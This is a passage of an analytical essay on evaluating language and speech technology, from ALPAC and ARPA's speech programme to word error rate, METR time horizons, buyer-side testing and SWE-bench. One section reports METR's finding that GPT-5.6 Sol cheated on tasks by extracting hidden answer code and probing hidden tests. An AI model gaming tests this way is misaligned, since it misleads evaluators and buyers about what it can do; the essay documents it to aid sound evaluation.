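For a buyer in 1965, this was good evidence. The scale was sensitive enough to separate better and worse human translators, and the raters broadly agreed. But a funder also needs to know how fast systems are improving, and Carroll had ratings for only one date. He expected later researchers to rate improved systems on the same scale. The committee made only one comparison over time. It found the sentences from a 1954 demonstration by Georgetown University and IBM more readable than output from the systems of its own day. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, calls this comparison perhaps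 a major flaw. The demonstration system could handle only a restricted set of sentences made for it, while the later systems worked on unprepared scientific text, and two of them were still prototypes. The comparison therefore can't show whether machine translation had improved or declined.

### The price of a reader's time

ALPAC estimated what it would cost an imaginary agency with 50 analysts to have 11 million words of Russian translated into English each year. The committee offered the figures "with diffidence" because it lacked much of the data.

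| Method | ALPAC's grade for quality | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Translators on the staff | Good | $440,000 |
| Outside contractors | Fair to good | $350,000 |
| Joint Publications Research Service | Fair | $240,000 |
| Machine output that an editor corrects | Fair | $400,000 |
| Uncorrected machine output | Unsatisfactory | $80,000 or more |
| Translators with computer-made glossaries | Excellent | $310,000 |

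The Joint Publications Research Service was a government office that sent work to specialists who translated at home. Its translations were much cheaper than corrected machine output, and quicker. The Air Force's machine translation centre took 109 days for an average document, while the Service promised 50 pages in 15 days.

Uncorrected output was cheaper still, so the committee worked out what it cost the people who had to read it:

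S = C_H − C_M − W · N · (T_M − T_H)

ALPAC put the cost of translating 1,000 words at $21.60 for a human and $7.63 for a machine, a saving of $13.97 before counting readers' time. It valued that time at $10 an hour and assumed that 1,000 words took 0.08 hours to read in human translation and 0.16 hours in machine translation, because Carroll's readers had needed about twice as long for machine output. Each reader therefore reduced the saving by 80 cents, so machine translation cost more overall once a text had 18 or more readers.

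One agency routinely made 175 copies of about 90% of its translations. With N = 175, the machine loses about $126 per 1,000 words (ALPAC printed $127.03, an arithmetic error). But 175 is the number of copies, and if only a tenth of the recipients read the document, the formula comes out almost exactly even. The committee itself suspected that agencies were paying for translations nobody read, so it had reason to doubt that there were 175 readers. It also made a mistake in the machine's favour by combining costs per 1,000 Russian words with reading times per 1,000 English words, although by its own conversion 1,000 Russian words become 1,350 in English. Correcting this lowers the break-even point to about 13 readers. ALPAC admitted that uncorrected output could still have saved money on documents that only a few specialists wanted, but thought there were too few such documents to keep a computer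 centre busy.

The committee's comparison of quality was weaker than its comparison of cost. Seven editors ranked ten translations, five from the Joint Publications Research Service and five from the Air Force centre, and preferred the Service's overall. Carroll calculated that the difference between the two groups was not statistically reliable. The translation ranked last, one of the Air Force's five, was a human translator's rough draft. Both facts are in an appendix, while in the body of the report the committee wonders why the Air Force pays more for inferior translations. The higher price would have been worth questioning even if the translations had been equally good.

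### What ALPAC recommended and what happened to the money

ALPAC found no shortage of translators. About 500 were registered with the US Employment Service in Washington, and the Joint Publications Research Service used only some 300 of its 4,000 translators in an average month. ALPAC saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation and recommended spending instead on practical improvements in translation, including better evaluation and computer aids for translators. It also wanted agencies to support computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science and not to judge it by its foreseeable use in translation.

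Colleagues at the Academy feared that sponsors who read only the report might end support for computational linguistics too. They asked Pierce for a further statement, which the Academy printed at the front. In it he proposed $2.5 million to $3 million a year, divided among four or five centres. This was more than the agencies had spent on machine translation in an average year, since ALPAC counted $19.8 million of federal spending over about a decade, or roughly $2 million a year. Hutchins thinks ALPAC's total was inflated because it includes linguistic research that people at the time did not consider machine translation, and probably a good deal of computer equipment. He puts American spending on machine translation research nearer $12 million or $13 million.

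According to Hutchins, substantial American funding for machine translation ended for about twenty years after the ALPAC report. People often say it fell to zero, but he lists projects that survived at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. In a news report on ALPAC, Nelson (1967) counted Texas, Georgetown and the CIA among the few American institutions still working in the field. The ALPAC report seems to have hastened a decline that had already begun. Some institutions had stopped earlier, including Harvard in 1964, and ALPAC's own accounts show Air Force support dropping from $1.5 million in 1959 to $0.7 million in 1965, with one exceptional year in between.

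Hutchins concedes that ALPAC was right about the quality of the systems and the value of aids for translators, but objects that it considered only American agencies that wanted to read Russian and overlooked the needs of commerce and industry. A firm that had to translate the same repair manual into five languages would have needed a different experiment, which nobody ran. The report had a broader effect because readers took its answer about whether these agencies should buy machine translation now as an answer about whether it could ever work.

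### Pierce's letter on speech recognition

Three years later, in 1969, Pierce turned to speech in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* titled "Whither Speech Recognition?". Furui (2015) reused the title for a retrospective on the field. As Furui summarises it, Pierce argued that people catch very little of what others say and fill in the rest from memory. On a noisy train, a native speaker of English can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. A general-purpose machine would therefore need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English. Nobody was close to building one, and special-purpose machines could do very little.

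Pierce also attacked the way researchers worked. He thought they had spent a great deal of money and time without gaining any simple, clear and certain knowledge, and that their so-called experiments were merely experiences. He blamed the funding as well, writing, "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour." He accepted that recognisers could get about 95% of words right with a small vocabulary and few speakers, but he saw no economic use for them. Reporting a percentage from a demonstration could not meet his objection, because he doubted that anyone learnt anything by achieving it.

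Furui reports that this judgement stopped speech recognition research at Bell Laboratories for several years, until Fumitada Itakura arrived from the Japanese telephone company NTT.

Pierce was surely right that listeners use what they know about the subject. But a person who asks a computer about one subject has only a limited range of sensible things to say, and programmers can build those limits into the machine. ARPA based its next speech programme on this idea.

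### The levels that ARPA set in 1971

ARPA asked a study group under Allen Newell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, what a speech understanding system might achieve in five years. The group answered with a list of performance levels, and the agency spent about $15 million on the Speech Understanding Research programme from 1971 to 1976. At the end, its contractors demonstrated four systems, including Harpy and Hearsay-II from Carnegie Mellon. The speech scientist Dennis Klatt reviewed the results in 1977 and compared Harpy's performance with the group's list.

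| | Level set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Connected sentences | Connected sentences |
| Speakers | Many, cooperative, with a General American accent | Three men and two women |
| Surroundings | Quiet room, good microphone | Computer terminal room, close-talking microphone |
| Adjustment to each speaker | Slight | 20 to 30 training sentences |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
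| Language | Artificial grammar, constrained task | Artificial grammar, requests for documents |
| Sentences misunderstood | Under 10% | 5% |
| Speed | A few times the length of the speech, at 100 million instructions a second | 28 million instructions per second of speech |

The error is semantic, so a sentence counts as correct if the system does what the speaker asked, even if it gets a word wrong. A system that transcribes "give me" as "get me" but fetches the right papers has made no semantic error.

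Harpy's designers compiled every sentence the grammar allowed, with the possible pronunciations of every word, into one large network. The program compared the incoming sound with paths through the network and kept only the most promising paths at each step. Hearsay-II had separate modules for levels such as syllables, words and phrases, which wrote their guesses on a shared "blackboard" where other modules could support or reject them. Erman and Lesser (1978), two of its designers, call the September 1976 demonstration a success. Hearsay-II ran between 2 and 20 times slower than Harpy. In a blind test of 23 sentences from one speaker, it misunderstood two, or about 9%. The exact binomial 95% interval for its true error rate runs from about 1% to 28%, too wide to establish whether Hearsay-II met the level.

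Harpy easily met the speed level, but the level assumed a computer that the laboratory did not have. Newell's group had based it on a guess about how powerful machines would be by 1976. Harpy actually ran on a machine that performed about 0.35 million instructions a second, so it took about 80 seconds to process each second of speech.

### How a restricted grammar made the target easier

Harpy's vocabulary of 1,011 words overstates the number of words it had to choose from at each point in a sentence, because its grammar allowed only about 33 on average. This average is the branching factor. The grammar excluded nearly all word sequences before Harpy processed any sound. For a sentence of eight words, a free choice among 1,011 words gives about 10^24 possible sequences, while a choice among 33 gives about 1.4 × 10^12.

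Results from the other systems give an idea of how much this helped. Klatt reports that Hearsay-II understood 91% of sentences with a branching factor of 33, but 74% when a looser grammar raised the factor to 46 with the same vocabulary. Bolt Beranek and Newman's system, with a factor of about 195, understood 44%, and System Development Corporation's, with a factor of 105, understood 24%. Grammar can't explain the whole gap between these two systems and Harpy, because they differed from it in many other ways and the system with the largest factor did not come last. But Newell's group had required an "artificial syntax" without saying how restrictive it could be. Each contractor had chosen its own subject and grammar, and one that chose a looser grammar was more likely to miss the required performance level.

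Harpy also recognised only the sentences in its network. If someone phrased a request differently, the program either failed or settled on the nearest permitted sentence. The test speakers used permitted sentences, so the 5% error rate does not include such failures. Suppose that 60% of library users' natural requests fit the grammar. Harpy would then understand about 57% of all their requests (0.60 × 0.95), or fewer if they spoke less carefully than the test speakers. Harpy had met the level as written, but a manager at ARPA could not tell from the 5% whether people could use the machine to find documents by talking to it.

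The contractors hoped for a second five-year programme, but ARPA declined. Accounts of its reasons differ. Some emphasise the narrow grammar, which left managers unconvinced that the researchers had met the performance level in any useful sense. Others mention slow and expensive computing. George Heilmeier, who became the agency's director in 1975, was also pressing AI researchers for military applications, and a system for finding abstracts of AI papers had no obvious military use. These reasons are compatible, and it is hard to say which was decisive. The agency had set the level in advance without deciding what it would do if a system reached it.

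Harpy's method of searching a single network and discarding weak paths resembles that of the statistical recognisers that took over in the 1980s. For a funder interested in promising methods, this was a better reason to continue the programme than Harpy's 5% error rate.

### Common scoring brings the money back

Church and Hestness recall that evaluation "was not a thing" when Church was a graduate student in the late 1970s. ALPAC and the 1971 levels were exceptions, but in everyday research each laboratory usually tested its system on its own recordings. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, changed this in the mid-1980s. In *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs*, he describes programmes that develop components for a wide range of military uses, demonstrate them in limited prototypes and "emphasize objective performance evaluation".

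The organisers of the tests agreed on a task with the researchers and published the scoring program. They gave every team the same training recordings, with correct transcripts, and held back a separate set of test recordings. On a fixed date, the teams received the test recordings without transcripts, ran their systems on them and sent in the output. NIST, which was not competing, scored it. The teams then met and explained what they had done. Research prizes such as ARC-AGI's use a similar arrangement and pay the winner.

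One early task, Resource Management, consisted of questions about naval ships, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, similar in size to Harpy's. In 1976, a contractor could have chosen among several grammars and reported only one score. This time the organisers fixed the grammars and published their perplexity, a statistical version of the branching factor. The grammar strongly affected the accuracy of Sphinx, a later Carnegie Mellon system that did not need training for each speaker. Sphinx recognised 96% of words with a grammar of perplexity 20, 94% with one of perplexity 60 and 71% with no grammar, when any of the 997 words could come next.

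The common score was the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substitutions (wrong words), D the number of deletions (missing words), I the number of insertions (extra words), and N the number of words in the correct transcript, called the reference. The scoring program lines up the output with the reference so as to need the fewest corrections.

Suppose the speaker says "show me the flights from Boston to Denver on Monday", which is ten words, and the system writes "show the flights from Austin to Denver on a Monday". The system has deleted "me", substituted "Austin" for "Boston" and inserted "a", so the word error rate is (1 + 1 + 1) / 10, or 30%. Because insertions count, the rate can exceed 100%. If the speaker says "yes" and the system writes "yes it is so", the rate is 300%.

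A second system gets every word right except "Boston", which it also hears as "Austin". Its word error rate is 10%, a third of the first system's, but the traveller still gets flights from the wrong city. A third system drops "me" and "the", inserts "a" and gets both cities right. Its rate is 30%, but the traveller gets the right flights. A semantic score would have ranked the three correctly for this traveller. But word error rate has advantages for a research programme. A program can calculate it in seconds, nobody has to argue about what a sentence means, and developers can use it to check every change they make. DARPA did score answers as well as words in a later series of tests on air travel, but this required the organisers to agree on a database and on what counted as a correct answer.

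The linguist Mark Liberman, and later Church, argued that this arrangement answered Pierce. A team could no longer impress a sponsor with sentences it had chosen itself, since it neither chose nor scored the test. A manager defending the budget could point to last year's error rate and this year's on comparable recordings. Liberman thinks this allowed the funding both to start and to continue. The arrangement also partly answered the complaint that nobody learnt anything, because when several teams work on the same data and explain their methods, everyone can see which ideas lowered the error.

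The argument is persuasive about what managers needed, but Church and Hestness's belief that nothing else would have brought the money back is harder to establish. Speech was already among the aims of DARPA's large Strategic Computing programme, launched in 1983 partly in response to Japan's plans for advanced computers. The evidence that Wayne's role was decisive comes mostly from people who knew him and worked in the field. Managers also could not tell from falling error rates alone why the rates were falling, because faster computers and more recordings could produce the same decline as a better understanding of speech.

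DARPA resumed funding machine translation in the early 1990s, again using common tests. Human judges scored the translations for adequacy and fluency, which closely resemble Carroll's fidelity and intelligibility. This time the agency repeated the tests, so it could see a trend.

### Whether common scoring rewards only small gains

Hirschman and Thompson warn that a good score can become more important than good research. The warning applies especially to a team whose next contract depends on the next test. The safest plan for such a team is to adjust the method that already works, because a new method usually starts out worse and may need several years to catch up.

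A funder who looks only at the ranking may drop a new method that is improving faster than its rivals, though scores from repeated common tests would show the improvement. It is a more serious problem when nobody enters a method in the test because it would lose badly for the first five years.

In 1995, some speech researchers thought that machines made about ten times as many errors as people and that incremental improvement would close the gap. Levinson (1995) disagreed in *Speech recognition technology*. He thought performance was much further from human ability and that a revolution in thinking was necessary. He was criticizing the confidence in small steps rather than common scoring itself. A year later, Hervé Bourlard, Hynek Hermansky and Nelson Morgan came closer to criticizing common scoring in *Towards Increasing Speech Recognition Error Rates*. They argued that researchers had to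 accept worse scores for a time if they wanted to explore really different methods.

The established statistical method improved through the 1990s, but progress then slowed. Neural networks, which had been used in speech recognition for decades, overtook it around 2011. That year, researchers at Microsoft reported cutting the word error rate on a common test of telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%. Other laboratories knew the test and had little reason to doubt the result, and most soon switched. By 2016 Microsoft claimed 5.9% on a similar test, about the same as professional transcribers. The common score therefore did not prevent a new method from replacing the old one, and it probably sped up the change. But it had given sponsors no reason to support neural networks while they scored worse. Some of the money for those years came from elsewhere, including the Canadian Institute for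 Advanced Research, which backed Geoffrey Hinton's work on neural networks from 2004 without requiring it to get the best score on a speech test.

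## Choosing a model for a job: what public scores tell a buyer

DARPA repeated its common tests to find out whether speech recognition was improving. A company that wants a language model to answer customers' letters has little use for that information. It has to decide which model to buy, if any, and developers offer it long tables of benchmark scores.

### How 19 practitioners used benchmark scores

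Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks in their daily work or had decided against it. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. They included doctoral students, engineers, a nurse and a venture capitalist. The interviewers first approached recognised experts and asked them to suggest others, then invited people through LinkedIn, X and their professional networks. They held the interviews in September 2024.

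All 19 people used scores to compare models. Researchers often wanted only a better score. One team leader said that a paper won't get published if its method doesn't beat the benchmark. People in products and policy needed to know whether a model was good enough, not just whether it was better than the last one. One scientist who worked on products got nervous whenever colleagues said a model was ready to launch because of its benchmark score.

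Low scores had more influence than high ones. When a score dropped, developers looked for mistakes, and a research engineer called a really poor result a "hammer blow" because it could end a project. A high score did not guarantee that anyone would deploy the model. One software developer, though, had never seen anyone launch a product, or hold one back, because of a benchmark.

Several of the practitioners built their own tests instead. At one company, staff read the model's output because the improvements they cared about were too subtle for an automatic score. A doctoral student who studied medical models had found that multiple-choice results did not reflect how the models performed in clinical settings. Speech recognition was an exception. Developers in that field found public benchmarks useful because word error rate is very close to what they want to measure, though one would still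 have liked native speakers to spend a few hours trying to make the model fail.

Hardy and colleagues spoke to only 19 people, all in the United States and 16 of them men, so the proportions can't be generalized to all buyers. Many of the 19 also developed models or benchmarks. When a low score stopped a project, it was often a drop in the score of their own unfinished model, whereas a buyer chooses among finished products. Developers have since replaced the models of 2024. That probably matters more for complaints about particular benchmarks than for the unequal influence of low and high scores, which has a simple explanation.

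### Why a low score is more informative than a high one

Suppose a buyer considers 100 models, of which 40 could do the job. The job requires the ability that a public benchmark tests, so 38 of these 40 score above 70%. But 30 of the 60 unsuitable models also score above 70%, because they lack something else the job requires that the benchmark doesn't test. Only 2 of the 32 low-scoring models are suitable (6%), compared with 38 of the 68 high-scoring ones (56%). The buyer can therefore drop the low scorers with little risk of rejecting a suitable model, but still has to test the rest.

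Making a first cut by overall score works only if the job requires the tested ability. In the invented example with 200 tasks, it would have ruled out system B, the better one for that buyer.

A benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it tests. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviews 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences to examine construct validity, the extent to which a test captures the ability it claims to measure. If a benchmark for "intelligence" has low construct validity, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading. The paper lists badly supported scientific claims, misdirected research and policies without solid evidence among the consequences. Bad purchases seem like another. The paper also includes a checklist for people who build benchmarks.

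*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts two older checks from psychology and political science to 56 benchmarks. Convergent validity means that tests of the same ability give similar results, and discriminant validity means that tests of different abilities give different results. A buyer can try a rough version of the second check on any published table. If a benchmark for legal reasoning ranks ten models in nearly the same order as a benchmark for school mathematics, a law firm that has seen the mathematics scores learns little more from the legal ones. This is true even if skill at law and skill at mathematics really do go together in these models.

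### Near-ties at the top of a ranking

After a buyer has narrowed the list, the remaining models often have almost the same score. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks modelled on more than 10 million user requests. The tasks included messy files and conflicting sources of information. GPT-6 Astra came first, passing 62.5% of attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4%, at about a sixth of the estimated cost per attempt. The top three were within 1.1 percentage points of each other, or about one task in 100. Another 100 tasks of the same kind could easily reverse their order.

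How much the price difference matters depends on what it costs to check the results. By the formula from the first section, (c + k)/p, a good result from Astra is cheaper only if checking each result costs more than about 280 times as much as an attempt with Sol. If an attempt with Sol costs 5 cents, that is $14. This is a plausible price for having a professional read a document for ten minutes, so a firm with expensive checkers might reasonably pay for the extra percentage point if it believed the difference was real. A firm that can check results automatically should choose the cheaper model.

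Ewington-Pitsos also compared five harnesses and found little difference between them, with average pass rates from 42.9% to 45.2%. So for everyday office tasks, a buyer can probably spend less time choosing the harness than choosing the model. The best model failed more than a third of its attempts, which should worry the buyer more than the choice of harness.

### METR's time horizons at 50% and 80% success

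Whether that failure rate is acceptable depends on how reliable the job requires the model to be. The best-known data on how the required reliability affects a model's rating come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed with a given reliability. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours. The model itself may take more or less time than the expert.

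To get such a figure, METR's researchers first timed people with relevant experience on a collection of mostly software tasks, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes. They then ran each model about eight times on each task. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the last step, in which METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

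p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a human needs, h is the 50% time horizon and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR's result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was a record when it came out. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, the model's 50% time horizon on METR's original set of tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80% time horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. Buyers therefore had a reason to switch to the new model if they could discard half its results, but hardly any if they needed four good results out of five.

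The two published figures determine the curve (h is 289 minutes and b is about 0.58), so a buyer can calculate what it implies for other thresholds.

| Required success rate | Longest task for Claude Opus 4.5, in human time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | METR |
| 80% | 27 minutes | METR |
| 90% | about 7 minutes | calculated from the curve |
| 95% | about 2 minutes | calculated from the curve |
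| 99% | about 7 seconds | calculated from the curve |

The last row is too uncertain to take literally. METR uses over a hundred tasks, and a few faulty ones that no model can pass would spoil an estimate at 99%. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus complained in May 2026 that 50% is a low bar and that there are no data at 95% or 99%. He is right, and many purchases depend on this range. For example, a firm can't use a payroll program that gets every fifth payslip wrong.

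A success rate doesn't show whether it is worth retrying a failed task. A model that scores 50% may have an even chance of success on every attempt at every task, which makes a second attempt worth paying for. But it may instead always solve half of the tasks and never solve the others, in which case paying for a retry is a waste of money. A buyer can find out which is true by running a few of its own tasks several times each.

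Even the 50% figures are rough. METR gave Claude Opus 4.6, the next version, a time horizon of about 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks were left that could show where its ability ended.

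### Cheating and the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR ran into a worse problem in June 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In another it put code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were.

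The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | – |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work because leaving out the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It instead based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

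The choice between the three is easier for a buyer than it was for METR. A firm that pays for a software repair gets nothing from one that only fools its tests, so a cheating attempt is a failure. But the firm has to detect the cheating, which METR did by reading through the attempts. A firm that relied on automatic tests alone would count the same attempts as successes and believe it had bought the model in the last row. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so a model could cheat more or less often for a buyer than it did for METR.

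### Why METR's hours are not the buyer's hours

METR's time horizons are based on how long tasks take people who have general skill in the field but have never seen the particular task, so a firm will get misleading predictions if it uses its own staff's times. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, mentions estimates that a specialist can be up to ten times faster. A repair that takes the firm's own programmer 27 minutes might therefore have taken METR's testers four and a half hours. Using the longer time lowers Claude Opus 4.5's predicted success rate on the curve above from 80% to 51%.

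The tasks also differ from ordinary work. METR itself lists the main differences: a program can score every task, the model never has to deal with other people or agents, few tasks limit the resources it can use, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* uses this list as part of a much harsher criticism. The time horizon still helps a buyer rule out models, because a model that can't do tidy, self-contained tasks of a given length is unlikely to do untidy ones. Witkin therefore goes too far in concluding that it is hard to say what of substance the measure reveals. But the time horizon is much weaker evidence that a model will succeed.

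OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, gives figures from the company's own research work, which is far less tidy. Agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the software that serves models to users. A buyer who knew only how long a task takes would have missed most of these differences.

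That same month, METR published new measurements on longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats a report by *The Information* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If this is METR's usual measure, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, it is many times longer than anything in OpenAI's data, where agents failed more than half of the tasks of two to four hours.

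Naam makes a similar comparison at 80% success. He puts the time horizon for real work at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for vague instructions and broken tools. Estimates that extend METR's trend to current models are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap is a difference in units, because specialists work faster than METR's testers. If they are ten times faster, a factor of three or four remains, probably because real work is untidy. These figures are rough, since METR did not measure these models on the old tasks and the adjustment is Naam's own.

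A firm that wants a model to choose which projects to pursue can also learn very little from the model's success at repairing software, because choosing projects takes judgement. For the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

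METR has also tried a measure in dollars, which is closer to what a buyer has to decide. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement, and the agent is the better buy only below it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. People needed about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The six models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain, and it applies to one unusual project that volunteers had already improved 78 times. But a firm that records what its own improvements cost could make the same comparison for its own work.

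### A buyer's own test with 300 invoices

Public scores can shorten a buyer's list, but the buyer still has to test the models that remain. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested six models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Two of the six led Epoch's own public index of AI capabilities, so a top rank there did not mean that a model was good enough for Epoch's work.

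In a hypothetical case, a small wholesaler wants a model to copy the supplier, amount and due date from invoices into its accounts. A clerk costs $1.50 per invoice and gets 1% of them wrong. The model costs 10 cents per invoice. Each error costs $40 to fix.

The wholesaler sets a maximum failure rate before it tests anything. The clerk costs $1.90 per invoice, including errors. The model costs 10 cents per invoice plus $40 times its failure rate, so it is cheaper if it fails on fewer than 4.5% of invoices. Some errors will also annoy suppliers, which the $40 doesn't cover, so the wholesaler sets the maximum at 2%.

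The wholesaler then draws 300 invoices at random from the past year, including crumpled scans and invoices in foreign languages, because people who pick by hand tend to choose typical cases. Two clerks agree on the correct entries before any model processes the invoices. An invoice counts as a failure if any of the three entries is wrong. The wholesaler also decides in advance to count invoices that the model refers back to a clerk as failures, since it would have to pay the clerk anyway.

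Model A gets all 300 right. This doesn't prove that it never fails, but it does limit how often it can fail. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so

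f ≈ 3/n

With 300 trials, the bound is 1%. If model A failed more often than that, it would have had less than a 1 in 20 chance of processing all 300 invoices without a failure. Model A therefore comfortably meets the wholesaler's requirement. With only 20 clean trials, the bound would have been about 14%, and the wholesaler would have learnt very little.

Model B gets two invoices wrong, an observed failure rate of 0.7%. Each failure raises the bound, which is about 4.7/n with one failure, 6.3/n with two and 7.8/n with three. Model B's bound is therefore 2.1%, and it narrowly misses the 2% bar, which is three times its observed failure rate. The wholesaler has to fix the number of trials beforehand, like the bar, because adding trials until a model passes gives bad models extra chances as well. Trying another 15 invoices, for example, would bring Model B's bound down to 2% if it got them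 all right.

As in the example with 200 tasks, a stricter pass mark also rejects good models. If the wholesaler required 300 invoices in a row without a failure, a model with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass only 22% of the time. A buyer who wants to avoid rejecting such a model needs to run more trials and allow a few failures.

Testing many models also makes it more likely that one will do well by luck. If 12 models each fail on 1% of invoices, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of them handles all 300 test invoices correctly is about 45%. The wholesaler would pick that model and wrongly believe it was better than the others. This is selective reporting again, except that the buyer is misleading itself. The remedy is to test the chosen model on 300 new invoices and use only the second result.

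### When 300 clean trials are worth less

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent. If all 300 invoices came from ten suppliers and each supplier always used one form, the model would probably get a supplier's invoices either all right or all wrong. The wholesaler would then have closer to ten trials than 300, and the upper bound on the share of suppliers whose invoices the model gets wrong would be about 26%. Running 30 invoices ten times each has the same weakness. It shows whether the model is consistent on those 30 but adds little evidence about other invoices.

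The rule also holds only if the checkers notice every failure. If they catch 80%, the bound for a run of 300 with no recorded failures rises from 1% to 1.25%. It rises much further when the model produces wrong results that look right, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests.

The bound holds only for invoices like the ones in the sample. If the wholesaler starts importing from Japan next spring, a bound based on last year's European invoices won't apply to the new ones. Fraud is harder to deal with, because people trying to defraud the firm look for an invoice that the model gets wrong and then send it repeatedly. Testing the model on a random sample of honest invoices gives no upper limit on how often that will work.

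Finally, developers often update a model without changing its name, and the clean run is then evidence about a model the wholesaler no longer uses. The wholesaler can ask for a fixed version, where the developer offers one, and keep the 300 invoices with their correct entries to repeat the test after every update. It should not use those invoices to improve its instructions to the model. If staff adjust the instructions until the model enters those invoices correctly, another clean run no longer counts as evidence about the wholesaler's other invoices, and they have to draw a new sample.

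## SWE-bench: one coding test used for research, risk assessment and sales

A public benchmark is harder to replace than a company's private test because people want to compare this year's scores with last year's. SWE-bench, which tests whether models can repair software, appeared in October 2023 and still featured in launch announcements in April 2026. By then researchers had used it to find out what models couldn't do, OpenAI's safety staff to track a possible danger, and several companies to sell models.

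### How a SWE-bench task works

Open-source projects keep their code in public repositories, mostly on the website GitHub. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature describes it in an issue. A programmer with a solution submits it as a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the code. Many pull requests contain tests, small programs that check whether the change works.

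In *SWE-bench* (2023), Jimenez, Yang and colleagues turned these records into a benchmark. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects, and kept those that maintainers had merged and that both resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests on the code before and after each fix, and kept only the tasks where at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it. This left 2,294 tasks.

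The model gets the text of the issue and the repository as it was before the fix. The repositories average 438,000 lines of code. Without seeing the tests, the model has to produce a patch, which lists the lines to add and remove. The benchmark's software applies the patch and runs the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it. It also runs tests that passed both before and after the fix, to check whether the patch has broken anything else. A task counts as resolved only if every test passes, and the model's score is the share of tasks it resolves.

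One task comes from Sphinx, a program that builds documentation. A user complained that Sphinx formatted the heading "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting was on. SWE-Llama, a model the researchers had trained, found the right function and rewrote it. But its version behaved as if the setting were always on, while the human programmer's version checked the setting first. One of the hidden tests builds documentation with the setting off, so the patch failed.

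Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench as a research tool. They thought that models had outgrown the existing benchmarks, and that most coding tests used self-contained problems that could be solved in a few lines. In their first results, Anthropic's Claude 2 did best, solving 1.96% of the problems. It solved 4.8% when they gave it exactly the files that the human programmer had changed, so finding the right files was only part of the difficulty. The benchmark was good for steering research because it was easy to score and models still failed nearly all of it. It was of little use to buyers or advertisers, since no model could do the work.

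The paper also dealt with two problems that became important later. To look for contamination, the researchers compared scores on tasks from before and after the start of 2023. They were reassured that Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones, but with scores that low, the comparison could hardly have detected a moderate effect. The researchers also warned that passing the tests was not enough, because models often wrote code that was less thorough, efficient or readable than a person's.

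### OpenAI's screening of the tasks in August 2024

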